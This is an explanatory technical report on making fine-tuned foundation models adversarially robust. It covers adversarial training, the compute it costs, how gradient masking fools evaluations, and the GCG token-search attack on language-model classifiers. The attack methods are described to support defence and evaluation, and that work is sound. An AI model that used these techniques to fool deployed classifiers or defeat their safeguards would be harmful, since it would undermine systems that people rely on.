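# Obtaining robustness in fine-tuned foundation models without adversarially training the pretrained model

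## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to be robust, and where can robustness be added?

A foundation model is a large neural network that one organisation trains on broad data and that others adapt to narrower tasks through further training, called fine-tuning. For instance, a hospital might fine-tune a public image model on a few thousand labelled scans. The resulting classifier can do well on ordinary scans but misclassify one that somebody has deliberately altered by an amount too small for a radiologist to notice. A model that keeps giving the right answer under such alterations is adversarially robust.

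The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it on the resulting inputs. This takes many times as much computation as ordinary training, so developers seldom do it to the largest models. Researchers have therefore looked for less computationally demanding ways to add robustness, either after pretraining or around the pretrained model. Nearly all of their evidence concerns image classifiers, most of them small by current standards. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a broad comparison of ways to fine-tune for robustness, covers 40 pretrained image networks of roughly 5 to 90 million parameters and leaves language models to a separate study.

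### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model err. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. A colour image stores each pixel as three values between 0 and 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most 8. In symbols, the change δ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry of δ. Other budgets (the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms) limit the total size of the change instead, and a model that resists one kind may well fail under another.

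Most results in this field come from two datasets. CIFAR-10 has tiny photographs in ten classes, and researchers usually attack it with a budget of 8/255. ImageNet has full-size photographs in a thousand classes, and the usual budget is 4/255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and the figure means very little unless the attack and its budget are stated.

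The definition assumes that a small change to the input leaves the correct answer unchanged, which is usually true. But in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the images that a strong attack had produced against their best CIFAR-10 model, and estimated that roughly one in ten no longer fitted its original label, such as a horse that no longer looked like one. The study was small, but it suggests that the realistic ceiling for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is nearer 90% than 100%.

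### Adversarial training, and one step of the attack

Adversarial training is a contest between two optimisations. In the notation of Bartoldson and colleagues, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In the inner maximization, an attacker finds the allowed change to the image that increases the loss most. The developer then chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data $\mathcal{D}$.

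Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One update is

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

With a budget of 8, an attacker can change a pixel value of 120 by at most 8 in either direction. A random start might move it to 123. The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image (ordinary training computes it with respect to the weights) and keeps only its sign. If the sign at this pixel is positive, a brighter pixel increases the loss, so a step of size α = 2 raises the value to 125. If the sign stays positive, the next two steps raise it to 127 and then 129. Because 129 is 9 away from the original, the projection moves it back to 128. All the other pixel values change at the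 same time, each according to its own sign, and one backward pass through the network per step computes all the signs.

PGD-K means K such steps. Bartoldson and colleagues train with ten steps of 2/255, enough to move a pixel value from one end of the permitted range to the other. Details vary between papers. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* describes PGD as starting from the unaltered image, with no random offset, and trains with APGD, which adjusts its own step size. After the last step, the developer updates the weights on the altered images. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

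Many papers use a variant called TRADES. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on the clean and attacked images. A coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so the developer can trade some clean accuracy for robustness or the reverse.

### From a pretrained network to a downstream task

Pretraining produces the backbone, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called features. Pretraining may use labels, as with ImageNet, or no labels. A backbone is "standard" if its developer trained it without adversarial examples and "robust" if the developer used them. For a new classification task, the downstream user adds a small classifier, normally one linear layer, on top of the backbone.

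Linear probing trains only that new layer and keeps the backbone frozen, so it draws new decision boundaries among the features learned in pretraining.

Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, including the backbone's, on the downstream task. It gives the user the most freedom to repair bad features, but it requires storing a separate copy of the whole network for each task.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning falls between the two, training only a small number of weights relative to the total. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds to each a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted between the existing ones. Visual prompts are trainable pixels or tokens added to the input.

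Contrastive learning is a way of pretraining without labels. The developer takes two related inputs, such as two crops of the same photograph or a photograph and its caption, and trains the network to give them similar features while pushing apart the features of unrelated inputs. The adversarial version changes the related pair: it becomes an image x and its own attacked version $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, write the adversarial contrastive loss for one image as

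$$\ell = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x^{\mathrm{adv}}),\,g(x))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{x^-}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x),\,g(x^-))/\tau\big)}$$

where g is the encoder (the part that computes features), sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts, and the $x^-$ are other images together with their attacked versions. The loss is small when the attack barely moves the image's features and when unrelated images sit far away. Labels play no part, so a developer can compute it before anyone has decided what the downstream task will be.

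### Testing a claim of robustness

The simplest test is to run PGD against the finished model and count the images it still classifies correctly. The model may get an image right because it is robust or because the attack was too weak to find a perturbation that would fool it. Any attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower that bound later.

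AutoAttack is the field's standard test of robustness. It runs four attacks: two versions of APGD, one method that searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and needs no gradient. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the difference from plain PGD is modest. Bartoldson and colleagues put it at about one percentage point for a 40-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10. They use that PGD attack, which needs less compute, to track their many training runs and AutoAttack for the main results.

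The "survives all" rule can be used to check published results. Suppose one attack defeats images 1 to 4 out of ten, and a second defeats images 4 to 6. Separately they leave accuracies of 60% and 70%. Together they defeat images 1 to 6 and leave 40%. Adding an attack can only remove survivors, so accuracy under a correctly run ensemble cannot exceed accuracy under any of its members on the same model, inputs and budget. If a paper reports higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under one of its four components, either something changed between the two runs or one of them has a bug. Plain PGD is not one of the four, so the rule does not strictly apply to it. But AutoAttack contains two tuned variants of PGD, so an AutoAttack accuracy well above the PGD accuracy is still suspicious.

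A defence can also make gradient-based attacks fail without making the model robust, which is called gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero, PGD fails, and the model appears robust. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, then use the result to attack the real system. This is an example of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a component that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation during the backward pass. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

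RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, has entry rules meant to exclude gradient masking. It accepts only defences that in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, classify without randomness, and contain no optimisation loop. Its maintainers say that defences which break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. The rules are reasonable for a leaderboard, but they exclude several of the defences that need less compute, which clean up the input with random noise or an iterative procedure, so these defences have no leaderboard scores to compare.

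AutoAttack has sometimes overestimated robustness, even for models accepted onto the RobustBench leaderboard. The clearest cases on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard involve MeanSparse, an operation added to a finished robust network to suppress small fluctuations in its features. Adding it to the leading network raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an APGD attack with BPDA reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. On another base network, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but accuracy was only 68.94% under the adapted attack. A third defence, which attaches a differential-equation block to an existing robust network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under attacks generated on the original network and transferred to the defended one. All these models kept most of their robustness because each contains an adversarially trained network.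 However, the apparent gains from the add-ons disappeared, which matters for foundation models because defences that require little compute are very often add-ons.

### How robust are the best models?

In April 2026, the best entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained adversarially with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A standard network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

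In a copy of the leaderboard's model list held by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the top ImageNet entry at 4/255 is a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy. Ecosyste.ms dates the copy to August 2025, but its age may not matter much, because *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of 186 robust models from the leaderboard, found none newer than 2024. *VanillaBench* gives a higher ImageNet record, 62.12% for a MeanSparse network. That is a plain AutoAttack score, and the model list has the same network at 58.92%, so it looks like another case of an add-on losing its advantage under closer testing.

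The leaderboard also omits at least one larger effort. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with a limit on how much each pixel value can change, for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. So 59.68% is a fair yardstick for models of ordinary size, but it understates what adversarial training can achieve at much larger scale.

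Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images, and robustness papers tend to leave out the comparison that would show by how much. Bunzel compared each leaderboard model with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a closely related architecture. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is rough because over half of the models were matched to a related architecture, while the ImageNet models were all matched to their own architecture.

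These figures are a useful sanity check. A reported robust accuracy of 80% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, for a standard backbone with a light add-on, would beat every adversarially trained model on the leaderboard. That is possible, but the attack used in the evaluation was more likely too weak, so the evaluation is worth checking before the method.

### Three meanings of "without adversarial training"

Papers that promise robustness without adversarially training the pretrained model can mean quite different things by it.

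Taken literally, robustness without adversarial training means that nobody trains on adversarial examples at any point. The defender might instead clean up each input at inference with an ordinary generative model, or alter the fine-tuning data. Developers use attacks only to test the finished defence, so the evidence for its robustness depends heavily on how good that test was.

Other papers confine adversarial training to a small separate module. Liu and colleagues train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, using the adversarial contrastive loss and a reconstruction loss. They place it in front of a frozen foundation model and train a new last layer without attacks. The foundation model takes no part in training the auto-encoder, which saves compute. They contrast this with earlier pre-processors whose training relied on the pretrained model's loss.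 Those pre-processors have few trainable weights, but training them still takes a lot of compute because every attack step runs forwards and backwards through the large network. The same applies to adversarial training of LoRA weights or of a linear probe on a frozen backbone.

The remaining possibility is that someone else has already adversarially trained the backbone. The user downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data, hoping the robustness carries over. Five of the 40 backbones in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* were adversarially trained, all on ImageNet. Someone still has to do that training, so the arrangement makes good sense when many people share one robust backbone. It doesn't help someone whose preferred model exists only in a standard version.

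Adversarial full fine-tuning of a standard backbone fits none of these descriptions because it trains the pretrained weights on attacked images, although only from the downstream dataset. We still include it in the comparison because a user with enough computing power would try it first. The table lists the stages at which someone can add robustness, with the computation each requires and the weights each changes.

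| Stage | What happens | Who pays for the robustness | Which weights change | Adversarial training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The developer pretrains on attacked inputs, with labels or with a contrastive loss | The model's developer, once | The whole backbone | Yes, at full scale |
| Reusable encoder | Someone fine-tunes a released encoder on attacked inputs for a short time and shares it | Whoever does it, once for many tasks | The encoder | Yes, briefly |
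| Full fine-tuning | The user trains on attacked inputs from the downstream task | The user, for every task | Backbone and classifier | Yes, on the downstream data |
| Linear probing or parameter-efficient fine-tuning | As above, with the original backbone weights frozen | The user, for every task; each attack step still passes through the backbone | The new layer or the small added set | Yes, of the trainable part only |
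| Pre-processor | The user trains a separate network to rewrite inputs before the backbone receives them | The user, for each dataset or domain | The pre-processor, and usually a new last layer | Usually, of the pre-processor only |
| Inference | The user purifies or otherwise processes each input when it arrives | The user, on every query | None, if the purifying model already exists | Not necessarily |
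| Fine-tuning data | Someone alters or selects the training examples, and the user then fine-tunes as usual | Whoever prepares the data | Those that ordinary fine-tuning would change | None in fine-tuning, though a robust model may help to make the data |

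## What does adversarial training cost at the scale of a foundation model?

Adversarial training multiplies the compute a training run needs. Fine-tuning on a few thousand images may take a night instead of an hour, but in pretraining a foundation model, the same multiplier applies to a run that is already expensive. The multiplier depends mostly on how many attack steps the developer takes, and it can be calculated by hand.

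### Deriving the multiplier

Suppose a network has N weights and is trained on D tokens, which are pieces of text or, in a vision transformer, patches of an image. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard approximations that a forward pass over all the data takes about 2ND arithmetic operations and a backward pass takes about 4ND. Ordinary training does one of each, so it takes about 6ND operations.

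The backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass because it does two jobs. Half of it carries the gradient back from layer to layer until it reaches the input, and the other half works out how each weight should change. A PGD step changes only the image, so it can skip the half that deals with the weights. That leaves 2ND forwards and 2ND backwards, or 4ND per step. Ten steps cost 40ND, and the weight update on the finished adversarial examples costs the usual 6ND:

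$$\frac{10 \times 4ND + 6ND}{6ND} = \frac{46}{6} \approx 7.7$$

Some code computes the weight gradients at every attack step and then discards them. Each step then takes 6ND FLOPs, and the total with 10 attack steps is 66ND, or 11 times ordinary training. With K attack steps, the multiplier is 1 + 2K/3 for code that skips these gradients and K + 1 for code that computes them.

| Attack steps | Multiplier, skipping weight gradients | Multiplier, full backward passes |
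|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 11 |

Bartoldson and colleagues report that an adversarial update with ten attack steps takes 9 times the compute of an ordinary update. Measured in forward passes, an ordinary update takes three and one of their adversarial updates takes 27. The ten attack steps account for 20 of these. The other seven come from the TRADES loss, which needs one forward pass on the clean image as a reference for the attack, then six to send both the clean and the attacked image through the network and back. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that reusing the clean output would save one pass, which would lower the multiplier to about 8.7.

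*A Guide to Robust Generalization* estimates that robust fine-tuning takes 10 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, a multiplier equal to the number of attack steps. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used the same rule of thumb, multiplying the clean training time by the number of steps. All these figures lie between 7.7 and 11, and the differences come from how the compute is counted.

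Measured hours vary much more. If an ordinary run spends part of its time waiting for images to load, the attack steps use time when the processors would have been idle, and the measured ratio drops below the calculated one. If the attack uses so much memory that batches must be smaller, the ratio goes up. Some papers report the time for one epoch (a single pass over the training data) and others for a whole run, and an adversarial run may need more epochs than an ordinary one. A figure in hours is therefore hard to interpret without the hardware, the number of attack steps and the number of epochs.

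Kannan and colleagues ran what they describe as the first PGD adversarial training on full ImageNet, using 53 workers with one P100 GPU each for about six days. That is roughly 7,600 GPU-hours for Inception-v3, a small network by current standards. The extra compute also limits what researchers attempt at the fine-tuning stage. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives it as a main reason for covering only classification, whereas a comparable benchmark without attacks also covered four other vision tasks.

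### The bill for a foundation model

Using the 6ND rule, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that pretraining LLaMA-7B, an early open language model from Meta with 6.7 billion weights, on one trillion tokens took about 4.0 × 10²² operations. Nobody has reported an adversarial version of such a run, so the figures for one are calculated. Ten-step adversarial pretraining would take about 3.1 × 10²³ operations with efficient code and 4.4 × 10²³ with inefficient code. At the peak GPU speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper, a thousand recent GPUs would finish the ordinary run in a little over a day and the efficient adversarial run in eight or nine days. Real runs fall well short of that speed, so both would take longer.

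For a model of this size, then, a large company could pay the multiplier if it wanted to. A developer whose ordinary run already fills its whole cluster for three months is in a different position, because 7.7 times three months is almost two years. (The calculation also assumes that the attacker can nudge the input in small continuous steps, as with pixels. Text doesn't allow this, and language models need separate accounting.)

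### What more compute buys

The multiplier assumes that the model and the dataset stay the same size. Robustness also benefits from larger models and a great deal more data, and Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how much. They trained eight convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, which the researchers measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of synthetic and real images (0 means that they match). For perfect data, the loss they fitted to these runs is

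$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where D now counts images. L is the TRADES loss under a 40-step attack. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but the 0.48 remains however large both become. A straight-line fit converts the loss into robust accuracy, and a loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90%, the ceiling mentioned earlier. Worse images raise the floor. With the best synthetic images the researchers had, it is about 0.56, which by the same conversion corresponds to only 84%.

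The small exponents make further gains expensive. To halve the first term, a developer needs about 18 times as many weights, and to halve the second, about 20 times as many images. Together that takes roughly 370 times the compute. For their best model, with 366 million weights and 500 million training samples, the two shrinking terms add up to only about 0.13 at the data quality available. Halving them would therefore raise robust accuracy by around five percentage points, and ten times the compute would raise it by two or three. (These are our calculations from the fitted values.)

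Reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current GPUs. According to the formula, that budget corresponds to a network of roughly three trillion weights trained on 45 trillion flawless synthetic images of the dataset's ten classes.

Even the record they did set took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, around a thirtieth of LLaMA-7B's pretraining, for a classifier of images 32 pixels wide. Training their networks takes about 7,822ND operations instead of 6ND. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine. Most of the rest is because D counts whole images and a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in each one, about 145 on average by our arithmetic.

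Some of the compute used in earlier work was avoidable. The previous record-holding network had 267 million weights and, according to the fit, too little data for its size. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights on more images and gained about one point of accuracy under AutoAttack. The smaller network also takes less than a third of the compute to run. The fit suggests that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, much as for ordinary language models.

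The 10³⁰ figure has much weaker support than the fit itself. It lies almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, and the study covers one dataset and one family of networks. The researchers themselves call for repeating the work with transformers on ImageNet. Their data do support the claim that, with the standard recipe on CIFAR-10, adding compute alone now improves robustness very slowly, which makes recipes that need less compute attractive.

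### Taking fewer attack steps

Around 2019, researchers introduced "free" adversarial training, which reduces the compute needed for attacks by using one backward pass to get the gradients for both the image and the weights. The developer repeats each batch several times, and each repeat updates the weights and moves the perturbation one step further. If the developer also divides the number of epochs by the number of repeats, the whole run takes little more compute than ordinary training.

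One-step training is a simpler method that starts from a random point within the budget, takes a single large gradient step and trains on the result. Its multiplier is about 1.7. Its weakness is catastrophic overfitting. At some point in training, often within a single epoch, accuracy under a multi-step attack collapses to nearly zero while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. The loss surface has become curved in a way that makes one large step miss the network's errors, while several smaller steps still find them. This is gradient masking again, but here the training produces it by accident. A developer who checks progress only with the one-step training attack won't notice it.

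Kannan and colleagues warned in 2018 that attackers could break one-step adversarial training on ImageNet. They tested two earlier defences, trained on attacks of one or two steps, against attacks with a budget of up to 16/255. The defences kept 1.3% and 1.5% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Kannan and colleagues' own multi-step adversarial training reached only 3.9%, although the budget was four times the one now usual for ImageNet.

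Most large-scale work has since settled on a few steps. *Generalist++* (2025), a method for reducing the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training, uses three PGD steps on ImageNet instead of ten to reduce computation. By the formula above, this lowers the multiplier from 7.7 to 3. But the ImageNet experiments also double the number of epochs to ensure convergence, which offsets much of this reduction.

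Whether a few attack steps are enough also depends on the model. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found that few-step attacks stayed more effective throughout training against transformers trained with its recipe than against those trained with the usual one. The resulting models were also more robust to strong attacks at test time, which makes sense because a model stops gaining robustness from training attacks that no longer cause errors.

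Adversarial self-supervised pretraining can take even less compute, but it then brings very little benefit. In masked-image pretraining, the developer hides most of each image and trains the network to rebuild the missing part. *AEMIM* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also trains the network to rebuild adversarial versions of the images. With two attack steps, an epoch took 2.2 to 2.3 times as long as with MAE, the standard method it builds on. Training on an attacked copy of every image would by itself roughly double the work. The attack adds little more because it runs only through the encoder, which processes just the visible quarter of the image. A faster version attacks a quarter of the images with one step and takes about 1.3 times as long as MAE.

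After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, however, almost no robustness remained. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of about half of 1/255, the AEMIM model kept 16.0% accuracy and the MAE model 11.9%. At larger budgets, accuracy fell quickly to zero. This is hardly a fair test of adversarial pretraining as a defence, because Xiang and colleagues mainly wanted better features for ordinary tasks, and before fine-tuning they discard the parts of the network reserved for attacked images. Their results also show that a one-step attack can greatly overstate robustness. With a budget of 1/255, about twice that of the 20-step attack, a one-step attack left the same MAE model with 42.8% accuracy.

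### Adversarial training at web scale

At least two projects have trained a large robust model on web data, so the compute required does not alone rule out adversarial pretraining. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* produced the billion-parameter ImageNet network mentioned earlier. Its framework, AdvXL, saves compute by doing most of the training on reduced inputs with a weak attack, then finishing with a short stage that uses full resolution and a stronger attack.

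The other project involved CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions. Many vision-language models use its image encoder. Until then, researchers had mostly made CLIP robust by briefly fine-tuning the released encoder on attacked images, which takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead pretrained CLIP adversarially from scratch on web-scale data. They report that their model, ΔCLIP, is about 20% more robust on ImageNet than the best earlier models. They then used it to build a vision-language assistant, Δ²LLaVA, which they also trained on attacked images. Its robustness rose by about 30% on image captioning and 20% on answering questions about images. The four team members came from a university and a national laboratory, and two of them had also worked on the CIFAR-10 scaling study.

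*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) attacked three assistants from the LLaVA family and found the same order. Robustness was low for the assistant with the standard CLIP encoder, medium for the one with a briefly fine-tuned encoder, and high for Δ²LLaVA. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because Δ²LLaVA was also the only one to go through adversarial instruction tuning.

Adversarial pretraining is expensive but not prohibitive, at least for image encoders. With two or three attack steps, it costs two to three times as much as standard pretraining, which a developer who can afford to pretrain CLIP once can probably afford. Downstream users still can't afford it, but they couldn't have paid for standard pretraining either. The developer could also spend the same budget on a larger or longer-trained standard model, and most customers will notice better clean accuracy before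 they notice robustness.

The jump on ImageNet is also a reason to be less pessimistic than the CIFAR-10 study, which predicts a gain of two or three points from ten times the compute. ImageNet has more classes and larger images, and researchers had trained far less heavily on it, so there was more left to gain. It is still unknown whether the curve flattens on ImageNet too.

### Language models: searching and training

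An attacker cannot change a word by 4/255. Attacks on language models usually add or replace whole tokens, and finding the right ones is a search problem. Howe and colleagues therefore split the cost of adversarial training into two parts:

$$C_{\text{adv}} = C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{train}}$$

They fine-tuned language models of very different sizes as classifiers, for example to recognise spam, and then trained them adversarially. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends ten tokens to the text. In each iteration, it uses the gradient to list promising single-token swaps, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. The gradient takes about as much compute as two forward passes and the trials take 128 more, so one iteration takes around 130 forward passes' worth of compute.

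In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, with up to 64 iterations each by the last round, and then trained on 1,000 examples. If we count every trial in the attack as a full forward pass, the search for attacks in that last round takes more than 500 times as much compute as the training. The real ratio is lower, because the added tokens come at the end and software can store and reuse its work on the unchanged text before them, but the search still clearly takes most of the compute.

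On the spam task, adversarial training with only 0.001% of the pretraining compute cut the success rate of an attack of fixed relative strength from 50% to under 10%. This robustness is narrow, because the classifier handled one task and was trained against attacks that put tokens at the end of the text. No model size reliably resisted attacks that put the tokens at the start. Scaling also favored the attacker, who could keep the same success rate with less than double the attack compute when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training.

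Larger models need fewer adversarial examples but more compute. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) used the spam data from Howe and colleagues and found that the number of training examples needed to push GCG's success rate below 10% fell with model size $N$ as $N^{-0.42}$. A model ten times larger would thus need about 38% as many examples, but if each takes ten times as much compute to find and train on, the total compute rises almost fourfold. The total still falls relative to pretraining compute, which grows in direct proportion to size for these models.

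The exponent may make the large models look more efficient than they are, though. The attack grows from 8 to 64 iterations over the training run, which lasts 5 rounds for the largest model and 60 for the smallest. By the third round, the largest model trains against attacks of about 42 iterations and the smallest against about 11. Some of the apparent efficiency probably comes from these stronger examples, which also take more compute to find.

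Searches that use less compute can fail here, much as one-step attacks do for images. Howe and colleagues also trained models against random tokens, which need no gradient. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that no model trained this way, at any size, reached the 10% target against GCG.

Attacking the embeddings is a more promising shortcut. An embedding is the vector that represents a token inside the model, and unlike the token, it can change by a small amount in any direction. The attacker can therefore follow the gradient directly, as with pixels, and skip the 128 trials. One step takes about as much compute as two forward passes, compared with 130 for GCG. Howe and colleagues accept that attacks on such internal representations find training examples with less compute than GCG, and suggest that these attacks could shift the balance towards the defender. But a perturbed embedding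 usually corresponds to no actual word, so a developer who trains this way still has to run a token-level attack to find out whether the model resists attacks made of real text.

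## Why does a downstream classifier depend on the robustness of the pretrained features?

In linear probing, the new layer receives only the features that the frozen backbone computes from the image. An attack that barely changes those features barely changes the layer's output, but one that changes them a lot may well change the layer's answer, and nothing in the layer's training on clean images prevents that. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) formalized this intuition in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, with two theorems that hold for any backbone, regardless of its training.

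### The adversarial sensitivity score

The theorems rest on a measure called the adversarial sensitivity score. For each image, an attacker looks for the permitted change that moves the features furthest. The score is the average of these distances:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\ \big\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\big\|_2$$

Here g is the backbone and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is straight-line distance. Nern and colleagues search for the change with 20 steps of PGD, using it to increase the feature distance instead of the classification loss, so a user can compute the score on unlabelled images before training anything.

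The scale of the score is arbitrary. If a developer multiplied every feature by ten and divided the final layer's weights by ten, all the predictions would stay the same but the score would be ten times as high. A score therefore means little unless we also know the size of the weights that act on the features.

Those weights form a matrix W with one row per class. Multiplying the features by a row gives that class's logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. If an attack moves the features by a distance d, the logit for a class changes by at most d times the length of its row. Let L(W) be the length of the longest row, so that no logit changes by more than L(W)d. At worst, the correct logit falls by that amount and all the others rise by it, which increases the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification) by at most 2L(W)d. Averaging over the images gives

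$$\text{adversarial loss} - \text{clean loss}\ \le\ 2\,L(W)\,S$$

This version covers a fixed set of images. Theorem 1 extends it to all images from the same distribution by adding $C\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/2n}$ for sampling error, where C is the largest possible loss, n is the number of images and ρ is the chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 images and a 5% chance of failure, the extra term is about 0.014C. The theorem also covers other losses, including some for regression, with a different constant in place of the 2.

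### When a prediction cannot change

Theorem 2 concerns a single image. Let $d_{\max}$ be the furthest that any permitted attack can move its features. If the classifier picks class y, no permitted attack can change its answer as long as, for every other class k,

$$d_{\max}\ \le\ \frac{z_y-z_k}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class k and $w_k$ its row of weights.

Suppose the logit for "horse" is 3 higher than the logit for "dog", and the difference between the weight rows for the two classes has length 1.5. A feature shift of length d changes the gap between the logits by at most 1.5d, so the attacker needs a shift of length at least 2 to close it. A shift of length 2 works only if it points exactly in the direction that most favours "dog" over "horse", and a shift at right angles to that direction leaves the gap at 3.

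The calculation has to cover every other class, because the class that requires the smallest feature shift to reach may not be the one with the second-highest logit. If the logit for "deer" is 4 below the logit for "horse" and the difference between their rows has length 2.5, a shift of only 4/2.5 = 1.6 could be enough to change the prediction from "horse" to "deer".

By Theorem 1, a smaller L(W) tightens the bound on the loss. Nern and colleagues tested this by penalising large weights in the final layer. For one backbone on CIFAR-10, L(W) fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the gap between adversarial and clean loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46, with the features unchanged. But halving every weight also halves the logits, so the ratio in Theorem 2 stays the same and no prediction changes. Some of the improvement may therefore be just rescaling, and it's hard to tell how much because they report losses without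 accuracies for this experiment.

### How loose the bounds are

To test the theorems, Nern and colleagues took two adversarially trained backbones from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and the other on ImageNet. They trained a new linear layer on each backbone for three tasks: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scenery). The normalised loss gap in the table is the difference between adversarial and clean loss, divided by 2L(W). By Theorem 1, applied to a fixed set of images, this gap cannot exceed the sensitivity score.

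| Backbone and budget | Task | Normalised loss gap | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 0.08 | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
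| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.33 | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The bound holds in every row, but the score is 12 to 55 times the loss gap it bounds. For the CIFAR-100 backbone on CIFAR-10, the upper bound on the increase in loss is about 8.6, and the measured increase is 0.74. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so the bound doesn't rule out a classifier that does much worse than guessing.

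Most of the slack probably comes from the direction of the feature shift. The score measures the shift's full length, but a ten-class linear layer's decision depends on at most nine independent directions. In a thousand dimensions, a random shift typically has only about 3% of its length along any given direction. The attack that moves the features furthest isn't random, but it doesn't necessarily move them toward a decision boundary.

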